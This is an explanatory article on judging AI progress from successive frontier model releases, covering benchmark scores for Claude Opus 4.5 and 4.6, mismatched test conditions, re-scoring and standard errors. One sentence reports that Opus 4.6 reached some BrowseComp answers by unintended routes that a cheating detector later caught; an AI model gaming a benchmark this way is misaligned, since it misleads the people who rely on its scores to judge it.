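# Judging AI progress from successive frontier model releases: gains, regressions and trade-offs between versions

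## What a model release reports, and what readers want to know from it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at its release. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models, and each releases a new version every few months. The developer publishes test scores with each new version, usually beside the scores of the version it replaces. Much of the public argument about how fast AI is progressing starts from the differences between the two sets of scores.

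The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models on the same work. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, so differences between scores are in percentage points. A model that goes from 40% to 50% has gained ten percentage points, but it also solves 25% more tasks than before. Both descriptions are correct, and they are easy to confuse.

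### The announcement, the system card and the small print

A release normally comes with two documents. The shorter one is an announcement for customers. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Claude Opus 4.5, covered new features, the unchanged price and a table of benchmark scores for the new model, earlier Claude models and competitors' models. As advertisements do, the text highlights good results, such as the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. It explains little about how the scores were obtained.

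A developer reports a new model's test results and safety findings in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages, of which about thirty cover capabilities. The rest covers topics such as refusals, honesty, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. Anthropic ran all the tests itself except where the card names an outside tester. It concludes that the model is "in almost all cases an upgrade" on Opus 4.5, but does about as well or slightly worse on a few tests.

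The numbers in a system card can change after publication. Anthropic corrected several in the Opus 4.6 card within about a month of the model's launch. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a better method of detecting cheating found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The corrections were tiny, but two people quoting a score for Opus 4.6 may be using different editions of the card.

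The captions and footnotes matter more, because a model's score depends on the test settings. Some of these concern the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. Another is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Opus 4.6 has four effort levels (low, medium, high and max), and customers get high by default. According to the caption of the card's summary table, however, the Opus 4.6 scores are averages over five trials at max effort unless a note says otherwise. For the older models' settings, the caption refers readers to the Opus 4.5 system card.

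Two footnotes modify the caption. One raises the number of trials to 25 for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The other concerns MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, where Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at max effort but 62.7% at high effort. Anthropic says it put the lower score in the table "to avoid cherry-picking". Opus 4.5 had scored 62.3%, so the table shows a loss where the high-effort score would have shown a small gain.

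### ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles

Three benchmarks in the Opus 4.6 table differ in what their tasks look like, how many tasks they have, who runs the test and what counts as a success.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and at most ten colours. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The key is unexplained and applies only to that puzzle. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge.

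People can solve the puzzles with some thought. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, and its human panel scored 60% on average. Estimates of how long a puzzle takes differ. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes in their sample, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the successor benchmark, gives about 5 minutes. Models could solve almost none of the puzzles at first. The best score on the May 2025 list was 3%, and Chollet and colleagues warned against reading much into any score under 5%.

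The benchmark has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, one public, one semi-private and one private. The foundation keeps the last two secret to prevent contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. Scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set, which is called that because the foundation has to send the puzzles to the developers' servers to run the test. The foundation requires the developers to keep no copy.

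The ARC Prize foundation runs these tests itself. Under its testing policy, it gives the model no tools and no agent harness, spends at most $10,000 on a run, and reports a single run rather than an average. The five trials in Anthropic's caption therefore presumably do not apply to the ARC-AGI-2 row, which is labeled "Verified". A model gets two attempts at each puzzle, as the human panel did. There are 120 puzzles, so each is worth a little over 0.8 points.

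### SWE-bench Verified: software issues

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and it edits the code. In one task, a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The issue shows the crash, and a test checks that the repaired function returns the right expression.

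The model is graded on tests it never sees. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and are included to catch edits that fix the issue but break something else. The model must pass every test, so a nearly correct fix gets no credit.

The word "Verified" refers to human checking. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 issues from SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark, for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the issues based on their labels. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 issues in Verified would take a developer under fifteen minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 in August 2024.

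By early 2026 the leading models scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and nearly every launch table included the benchmark. But OpenAI had by then stopped reporting scores because it had found serious faults in the benchmark, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some testers also use only part of the 500-issue set. For example, the scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page come from the 484 issues that the research institute has validated on its own machines.

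### MCP-Atlas: errands with tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface that lets a model find and use outside tools, such as a search engine, a database or a company's messaging system. An MCP server is a program that offers a group of related tools. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 human-written tasks that draw on 36 real servers with 220 tools in total. Half of the tasks are public, and the rest are kept private.

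The request in each task doesn't name any tools. The model is given 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them, and the rest are plausible decoys. In 98.6% of tasks, the necessary tools are on at least two servers.

Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes a sample task. A user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and then for the start date and locality of the user's own most engaging advertising campaign from 2015 to 2023. The model has to find the paper and query a separate database for the campaign. Three campaigns tie for most engaging, which complicates the task.

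Scoring works on the final answer alone, so the model may take any route to it. The authors of each task split the correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge, which is a language model that marks another model's answers, then compares the answer with one claim at a time and gives 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for wrong or missing. The average of these marks is the task's coverage, and the task counts as passed if coverage reaches 75%. Scale AI works through a case with four claims, marked 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

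coverage = (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 50%

Since 50% is below 75%, the model fails the task and gets no credit for the half it got right. Marks of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would have come to exactly 75% and earned a full pass. In the advertising task, GPT-5 satisfied all five claims. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaigns, so it satisfied only two of the five and failed with a coverage of 40%.

The benchmark's headline number is the pass rate, the share of tasks passed. It can be well below the mean coverage. Under the scoring in use when Opus 4.6 came out, Opus 4.5 had a mean coverage of 78.5% and a pass rate of 62.3%.

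### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Here are the results for these three benchmarks in the system card's summary table, together with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | 37.6% | 68.8% | +31.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing Python code | 80.9% | 80.8% | −0.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | Errands with outside tools | 62.3% | 59.5% | −2.8 |
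| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 59.8% | 65.4% | +5.6 |

These scores appear to show a very large gain in reasoning, no progress in coding and a loss in tool use, though Scale AI found no loss when it re-scored both models in April 2026. The reasoning gain of 31.2 points means about 37 more puzzles solved on a set of 120.

These four rows make the release look more mixed than the full summary table does, because they include both of its falls. Scores rose in nine of the table's 11 rows. Apart from the two rises shown here, the gains run from 0.3 points on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 14 languages, to 6.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, in which the model operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. Opus 4.5 had already scored 98.2% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer support, so Opus 4.6 had little room to improve and reached 99.3%. This benchmark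 is saturated, meaning that the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models.

### Four questions for one table

People use a table like this to answer at least four questions, often without saying which one they mean. They may want to know whether the new version is better at a given task, whether it is better overall, whether it will break something that used to work, or whether the field as a whole is speeding up. A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

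Being better at a given task needs a more careful definition than it seems to. A model may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next, so what changes between versions is its chance of success. Write p₁ for a model's chance of solving the first task in a benchmark, p₂ for the second, and so on up to the last of N tasks. On a benchmark that counts solved tasks, the score to expect is the average of these chances:

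expected score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

The new version is better at a task if its p for that task is higher. A programmer who wants help with Python code can start from the SWE-bench Verified row and ignore the puzzles. But that row is an average over 500 issues, and the programmer's work may resemble only some of them.

Whether the new version is better overall depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. The plain average of the 11 changes is a gain of 5.1 points. More than half of that comes from ARC-AGI-2, and without it the average drops to about 2.5. Neither average is clearly the right one, because nobody chose the 11 benchmarks to represent what people do with the model.

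A company that has built a product on Opus 4.5 worries instead about regressions, which are losses of performance from one model version to the next, and especially about negative flips, which are tasks that the old version solved and the new version fails. An average score can hide these completely. A fall of 0.1 points over 500 issues amounts to half an issue. It could mean that almost nothing changed, or that the new version lost thirty issues and gained about as many others, and a launch table would look the same in both cases. Results for each task would distinguish the two, and some testers publish them, including ARC Prize for its public testing.

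The question with the largest stakes is whether the field is speeding up. Some people expect an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI research, which in turn produces better AI systems, and they look for early signs of it in benchmark scores. A single launch table can't show such signs. Two versions with known release dates give one rate of improvement, so detecting a change in the rate takes at least three versions scored on the same scale, and one company's models show only that company's progress. The apparent pace also depends a good deal on the benchmark. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in May 2025 to 68.8% with Opus 4.6 nine months later. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and described progress there as having slowed.

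## Matching the test conditions before comparing two scores

If two model versions take a benchmark under different conditions, the gap between their scores reflects both the new version and the new conditions, and a reader can't separate the two effects from the scores alone. Eight conditions have to match: the task set and its version, the harness, the tools, the limits on turns or tokens, the effort setting, the judge, the number of attempts and the organisation that ran the test. Most mismatches can be detected, usually from a footnote.

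### Tasks, harness, tools and limits

Two scores on one benchmark may come from different sets of tasks. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 issues because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%. On the full set it could score from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the remaining 23 it solved.

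A similar mix-up is possible with MCP-Atlas because half of its tasks are public, and a score can cover either that half or the full set. On Scale AI's current leaderboard, Opus 4.6 passes 79.0% of the public tasks and 76.8% of all tasks, while Opus 4.5 passes 73.4% and 69.8%. The gain is 5.6 points on the public tasks and 7.0 on the full set. Comparing the older model's public score with the newer model's full score gives a gain of only 3.4 points. Readers can catch the mismatch by checking how many tasks each score covers, if the tester reports it.

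The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two harnesses. It scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, which Anthropic also used for Claude and Google's models, and 64.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding program. The summary table for Opus 4.6 lists the 64.7% score next to 65.4% for Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 leads by 0.7 points if the OpenAI model runs in Codex CLI, and by 7.9 points if both models run in Terminus-2.

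If an old model's score changes from one launch to the next, the test harness may have changed. When Claude Opus 4.6 launched, it scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known security flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it raised Opus 4.6's score to 73.8% because it had adjusted the harness to draw out more of the model's ability. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the original 66.6% would therefore overstate the improvement between the two models by 7.2 points.

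The prompt is part of the harness too. Anthropic added a short instruction to the SWE-bench Verified prompt telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools heavily, write its own tests first and look for root causes, and the score rose from 80.84% to 81.4%. That gain is small, but it is several times the size of the 0.1-point drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

How much a new model improves on the previous one may depend on whether they can use tools. FigQA is a set of questions about figures in biology papers. Without tools, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 1.4 points (58.0% against 56.6%). When both could crop the images, it beat Opus 4.5 by 8.9 points (78.3% against 69.4%).

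Scores with and without tools are easy to confuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, the blogger thezvi says Opus 4.5 scored 68.7% without the cropping tool on CharXiv, a test of reading charts. According to the system card, the model scored 68.7% with the tool and 65.7% without it.

Limits on turns or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) hurt models that use many of them to reach an answer. Anthropic ran BrowseComp with different total token limits. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored higher with a larger limit, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, so the gap between Sonnet and the two Opus models depends on the limit.

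Unfinished runs are a sign that a limit is too tight. In results that thezvi quotes, Håvard Ihle tested Opus 4.6 on the WeirdML benchmark, and several times the model couldn't finish within 128,000 tokens. Ihle had to run five of the tasks at medium effort to get any result. The same token limit can also hold less text for one model than for another. Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says the same input can take up to 35% more tokens with the newer model.

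### Effort settings

Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at max, according to Anthropic. Opus 4.5's published score was 59.8%. Changing the effort setting moved Opus 4.6's score by up to 10.3 points, nearly twice the 5.6-point gain between versions. At low effort, Opus 4.6 produced 40% fewer tokens than at max but scored below Opus 4.5's published result, so customers who choose low effort to save money may not get the advertised improvement.

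A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. Opus 4.6 did worse on MCP-Atlas at max effort than at high. On a test of finding repeated items in texts of up to about a million tokens, it scored 78.3% with a fixed allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens and 76.0% at max effort. Anthropic ran BrowseComp with thinking turned off because the model did better that way. On ARC-AGI-2, the effort setting made little difference because the model tended to use up the available thinking tokens at every level.

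A tester has to choose whether to compare the two versions at the same setting, at each one's highest setting, or at the setting where each scores best. The last option favours whichever version the tester tried at more settings, because every extra setting is another chance of a lucky score.

The same effort setting can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 uses more reasoning than Opus 4.6 at the higher effort levels. The software company Hex, a customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement, found Opus 4.7 at low effort roughly equal to Opus 4.6 at medium. Comparing the models at equal cost or equal token use avoids the problem. In Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, Opus 4.6 was 20 points more accurate than Opus 4.5 for the same average number of tokens.

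Two scores can also come from tests with different thinking settings, even when other conditions match. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with thinking disabled. *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, a review of the release by the vendor Vellum, lists Opus 4.6 at 65.4% in the same comparison. That score dates from February, when Opus 4.6 was tested with thinking at max effort. Both tests used the same harness and computing resources, but apparently not the same thinking setting.

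### Judges, attempts and testers

Changing the judge can change scores even when the models' answers stay the same. For WebArena, which tests how well models use websites, Anthropic replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of some answers and rewrote the judge's instructions. Anthropic used the new judge for every Claude model in its table, so those scores are comparable with each other. The table also lists outside systems, such as WebTactix at 74.3%, whose scores may well come from the original judge.

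The same problem arises with scoring rules that involve no judge. In GraphWalks, a model must trace links through a very long list, and the correct answer is sometimes empty. The published scoring rule gives zero for a correct empty answer, but Anthropic gave full credit. The fix is sensible, but as thezvi points out, Anthropic's scores can't be compared with those from other testers without knowing how often the correct answer is empty.

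"Number of attempts" can mean how many tries a model gets at each task or how many runs the tester averages. More tries per task raise the score. On WebArena, Opus 4.5 solved 65.3% of tasks with one try and 73.0% with five, while Opus 4.6 solved 68.0% with one and 74.0% with five. Comparing Opus 4.5's five-try score with Opus 4.6's one-try score would make a 2.7-point gain look like a 5.0-point loss.

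Averaging more runs doesn't raise the expected score, but it makes the score steadier. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Two testers who match all the conditions above may still use different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed from those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

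To measure the effect, the engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the model's score rose by 6 points.

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, mostly on tasks the model would have failed anyway, so the score changed by no more than noise. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

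In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a lot of data-science software. Under a tight memory limit, the installation runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other AI models avoid this by coding the mathematics from scratch, so the memory limit can change which one scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points on 227 problems. The engineers haven't rigorously tested models other than Claude. They advise being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. That would include Opus 4.6's 0.7-point lead over OpenAI's entry on Terminal-Bench.

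### How a loss on MCP-Atlas became a gain

The MCP-Atlas comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shows how much several of these conditions can together change the result. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 2.8 points lower than Opus 4.5 at max effort and 0.4 points higher at high effort.

The scores may also have come from different testers. In Anthropic's table, the scores for Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 match, to the decimal, those Scale had published, so they probably came from Scale's own runs. The system card names no outside tester for the Opus 4.6 score.

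In April 2026, Scale AI changed the test in three ways and re-scored every model on its leaderboard.

A better judge replaced the old one. Because a task needs 75% coverage to pass, a small change in judging can decide the result. If the old judge marks four claims 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, coverage is 62.5% and the task fails, but if the new judge gives the last claim 0.5, coverage reaches 75% and the task passes.

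Scale AI also added retries for transient tool errors, which are temporary failures that may not recur on a second attempt. Before, a model could have failed a task because of such an error, even if it had made no mistake.

Finally, Scale AI replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. A model can make several tool calls in one turn, so under the old limit a model that made five per turn could make 100 calls, while a model that made one per turn could make only 20. Scale AI says the new limit treats both styles equally.

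The new scores were higher for all five models for which both scores are available, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Before April 2026 | After re-scoring | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 59.5% | 76.8% | +17.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| Opus 4.5 (high effort) | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 67.6% | +7.0 |

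The 2.8-point loss from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 became a gain of 7.0 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 8.2 points behind Opus 4.5 to half a point ahead. The changes are so uneven that adding a fixed number to an old score won't make it comparable with a new one. Some of this unevenness may come from settings other than the three that Scale AI lists, since the older scores don't always come with an effort level.

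It isn't clear which change helped Opus 4.6 so much. At max effort, the model may have taken more turns to explore and check its work, and often hit the 20-turn limit. That would also explain why it had done better at high effort. But Scale AI hasn't published the effect of each change separately, and the new judge or the retries could be responsible. To find out, someone would have to run both models with one change at a time.

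The re-scored comparison still isn't fully matched, because Opus 4.6 ran at max effort and Opus 4.5 at high. Anthropic revised the effort levels with Opus 4.6, so high may have been the top setting for Opus 4.5, in which case both models ran at their highest setting. Under the old rules, Opus 4.6 scored 3.2 points lower at max than at high. The leaderboard has no high-effort score for it under the new rules, so the gain at equal effort could be larger or smaller than 7 points. Matching the effort levels also wouldn't show whether a 7-point gain is more than noise.

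The old numbers are also still in circulation. Scale AI's leaderboard page still lists Opus 4.5 in its text as the top performer at 62.3%, although the table below gives the model 69.8%. The method description still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, apparently left over from before the change. In a footnote to its Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic says it updated the Opus 4.6 score to reflect the revised grading. Vellum gives the updated score as 75.8%, a point below Scale AI's. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.3 points, 79.1% to 76.8%. With Opus 4.6's original score of 59.5%, the lead would seem to be 19.6 points.

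### One harness for every model, or each model's own

Harness effects are largest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, in two harnesses, with these results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

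| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh (extra high) | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses give the model different kinds of memory. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model itself writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes a long history.

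The effect of the effort setting also depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, scores differed by up to 45 points across effort settings, and the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, all six scores were within about 3 points of each other. The best run there cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best run in the Standard harness.

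TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness the gain was 55 points, not 92, which is still very large. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

The dispute over which harness to use began before Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued that the official harness made Sol look much weaker than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning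 and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many tokens. They recommend testing models with these settings because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in its products.

The main argument for a common harness is that it keeps human engineering out of the result. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for a particular task. In testing with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A common harness also lets people compare models from different companies under the same rules.

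The Duke result is good evidence against harnesses built for particular games, but weaker evidence against the settings OpenAI wants, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any game. A common harness can still be unfair, since discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it. But if each company supplies its own memory system, a comparison between companies covers those systems as well as the models.

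ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A customer deciding what to buy will usually care more about the Provider Adapter score, provided the product includes those features. The Standard score is the safer choice for tracking progress across companies and over time.

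It is also reasonable to compare two versions of a company's model in the company's own harness, as long as both run in it. Otherwise the new version gets credit for software that might also have helped the old one. For Sol and Astra, the closest figures are Sol's 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction and Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. But Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, suggest that the public games are easier, so this comparison probably understates the gain.

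## Testing whether a difference exceeds noise

Two scores can differ by luck even when the test conditions match. In *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic asked whether a model that beats another on a benchmark is more capable, or whether the choice of questions happened to suit it. The post introduced *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applies methods routine in other experimental sciences to language models. Many later writers on the subject build on this paper.

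### Tasks, runs and judges

A model's score depends partly on luck in which tasks the benchmark includes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues, but people read the score as a measure of how well a model repairs software in general. Another 500 issues of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and both would give the same answers if asked again. The lead is still weak evidence that the second model is better, because a new set of 100 questions would typically change a score of 50 by about 5. This error disappears only if the goal is to solve those particular tasks, as with a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

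Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. Models choose their words partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the test environment as causes. For example, MCP-Atlas tasks call live services that may respond differently on another day. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic ran each task 15 times in three batches at different times to even out such changes.

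On benchmarks like MCP-Atlas, the LLM judge is another source of error. A judge that is too strict is probably too strict on most tasks, so adding tasks doesn't average the error away. The formulas below don't account for this error.

### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If a model tries each of n tasks once and passes a share p of them, then

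standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the standard error of its score is √(0.808 × 0.192 / 500) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points. Halving that error would require four times as many tasks.

A difference between two scores contains the chance errors of both:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Opus 4.5 also has a standard error of about 1.8 points on this benchmark, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points.

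By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good models would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference to 1.96 above it, and is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, are 250 problems in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it became three times as large. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so 2.5 points may be too low.

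*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that methods based on the central limit theorem work for benchmarks with thousands of tasks but usually understate uncertainty, often by a lot, on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred. ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench 2.0 are both that small.

### What 25 runs can fix

Anthropic averaged 25 runs of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. To see what this achieves, it helps to split the error into two parts:

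standard error = √((V_tasks + V_runs/K)/n)

Here K is the number of runs per task. V_tasks measures how much the model's chance of success varies from one task to another, and V_runs is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. Extra runs shrink only the term V_runs/K.

In Miller's worked example, the chances of success on each task are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. On 500 tasks, the standard error would be 2.24 points with one run per task, 1.58 with four and 1.34 with 25. Even infinitely many runs would only reduce it to 1.29, so getting below that requires more tasks.

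Counting the 12,500 attempts as 12,500 tasks would be a mistake. It would give Opus 4.6 a standard error of only 0.35 points, which is an upper limit on the run noise alone. Wang finds the same mistake in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, where the confidence intervals cover run noise but not the choice of tasks.

Testers can also reduce run noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another. At zero temperature, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This removes the run noise but makes the results vary more from question to question. In Miller's own example, V_tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes the model's behaviour.

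### Comparing the two versions task by task

The two versions attempt the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. The unpaired formula above treats their scores as if they came from different tests. A paired comparison takes the difference on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences, so the shared difficulty largely cancels.

With one attempt per task, the error depends on how many results changed. If the new version passes b tasks that the old one failed, and fails c tasks that the old one passed, then for b and c of similar size

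paired standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

If Opus 4.6 had gained thirty SWE-bench issues and lost thirty others, the paired standard error would be √60/500, or about 1.5 points. The unpaired formula gives 2.5 points because it treats the two versions' results as independent. If they were independent, about 155 of the 500 results would differ, rather than 60.

Miller also gives a version that needs only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' results:

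paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r is 0.5 and the models have similar scores, this equals the standard error of a single model.

Averaging repeated runs helps much more when the comparison is paired, because most of the remaining error is then run noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect only differences of 11 points or more. Either pairing the results or averaging many runs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

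Wang also uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two ways of training a model. The unpaired analysis doesn't show which is better. In the paired analysis, the difference is 1.7 standard errors, and it rises to 3.5 when Wang averages the results over five successive training checkpoints. Anthropic's 25 runs could therefore support a much more precise comparison than the launch table does, if the company had also run Opus 4.5 many times and published the results for each issue.

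### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The system card shows 95% intervals on some charts but not in its summary table. The table here adds them, using the unpaired formula. It also includes GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | −0.1 | 2.5 | −5.0 to +4.8 |
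| MCP-Atlas at launch | 1,000 (assumed) | −2.8 | 2.2 | −7.1 to +1.5 |
| MCP-Atlas re-scored | 1,000 | +7.0 | 2.0 | +3.1 to +10.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | +31.2 | 6.1 | +19.2 to +43.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | +5.6 | 7.2 | −8.6 to +19.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | +4.3 | 3.1 | −1.8 to +10.4 |

The formula assumes one run per task, so the standard errors are probably too high where Anthropic averaged several.

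The half-issue fall on SWE-bench Verified gives no reason to think that Opus 4.6 is worse at repairing code. But it doesn't show that the two versions are equally good either, since a true gain or loss of four points would fit the data. Showing that they are equal takes an equivalence test, like those in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The tester sets in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then checks that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were two points either way, the SWE-bench Verified result would fail the test.

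The 2.8-point drop in the launch scores for MCP-Atlas doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 is worse on this benchmark, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks. If it used only the 500 public ones, the standard error rises to 3.1 points and the evidence is weaker still. The card describes Opus 4.6 as slightly worse on this benchmark, and its score was lower, but the difference may be noise.

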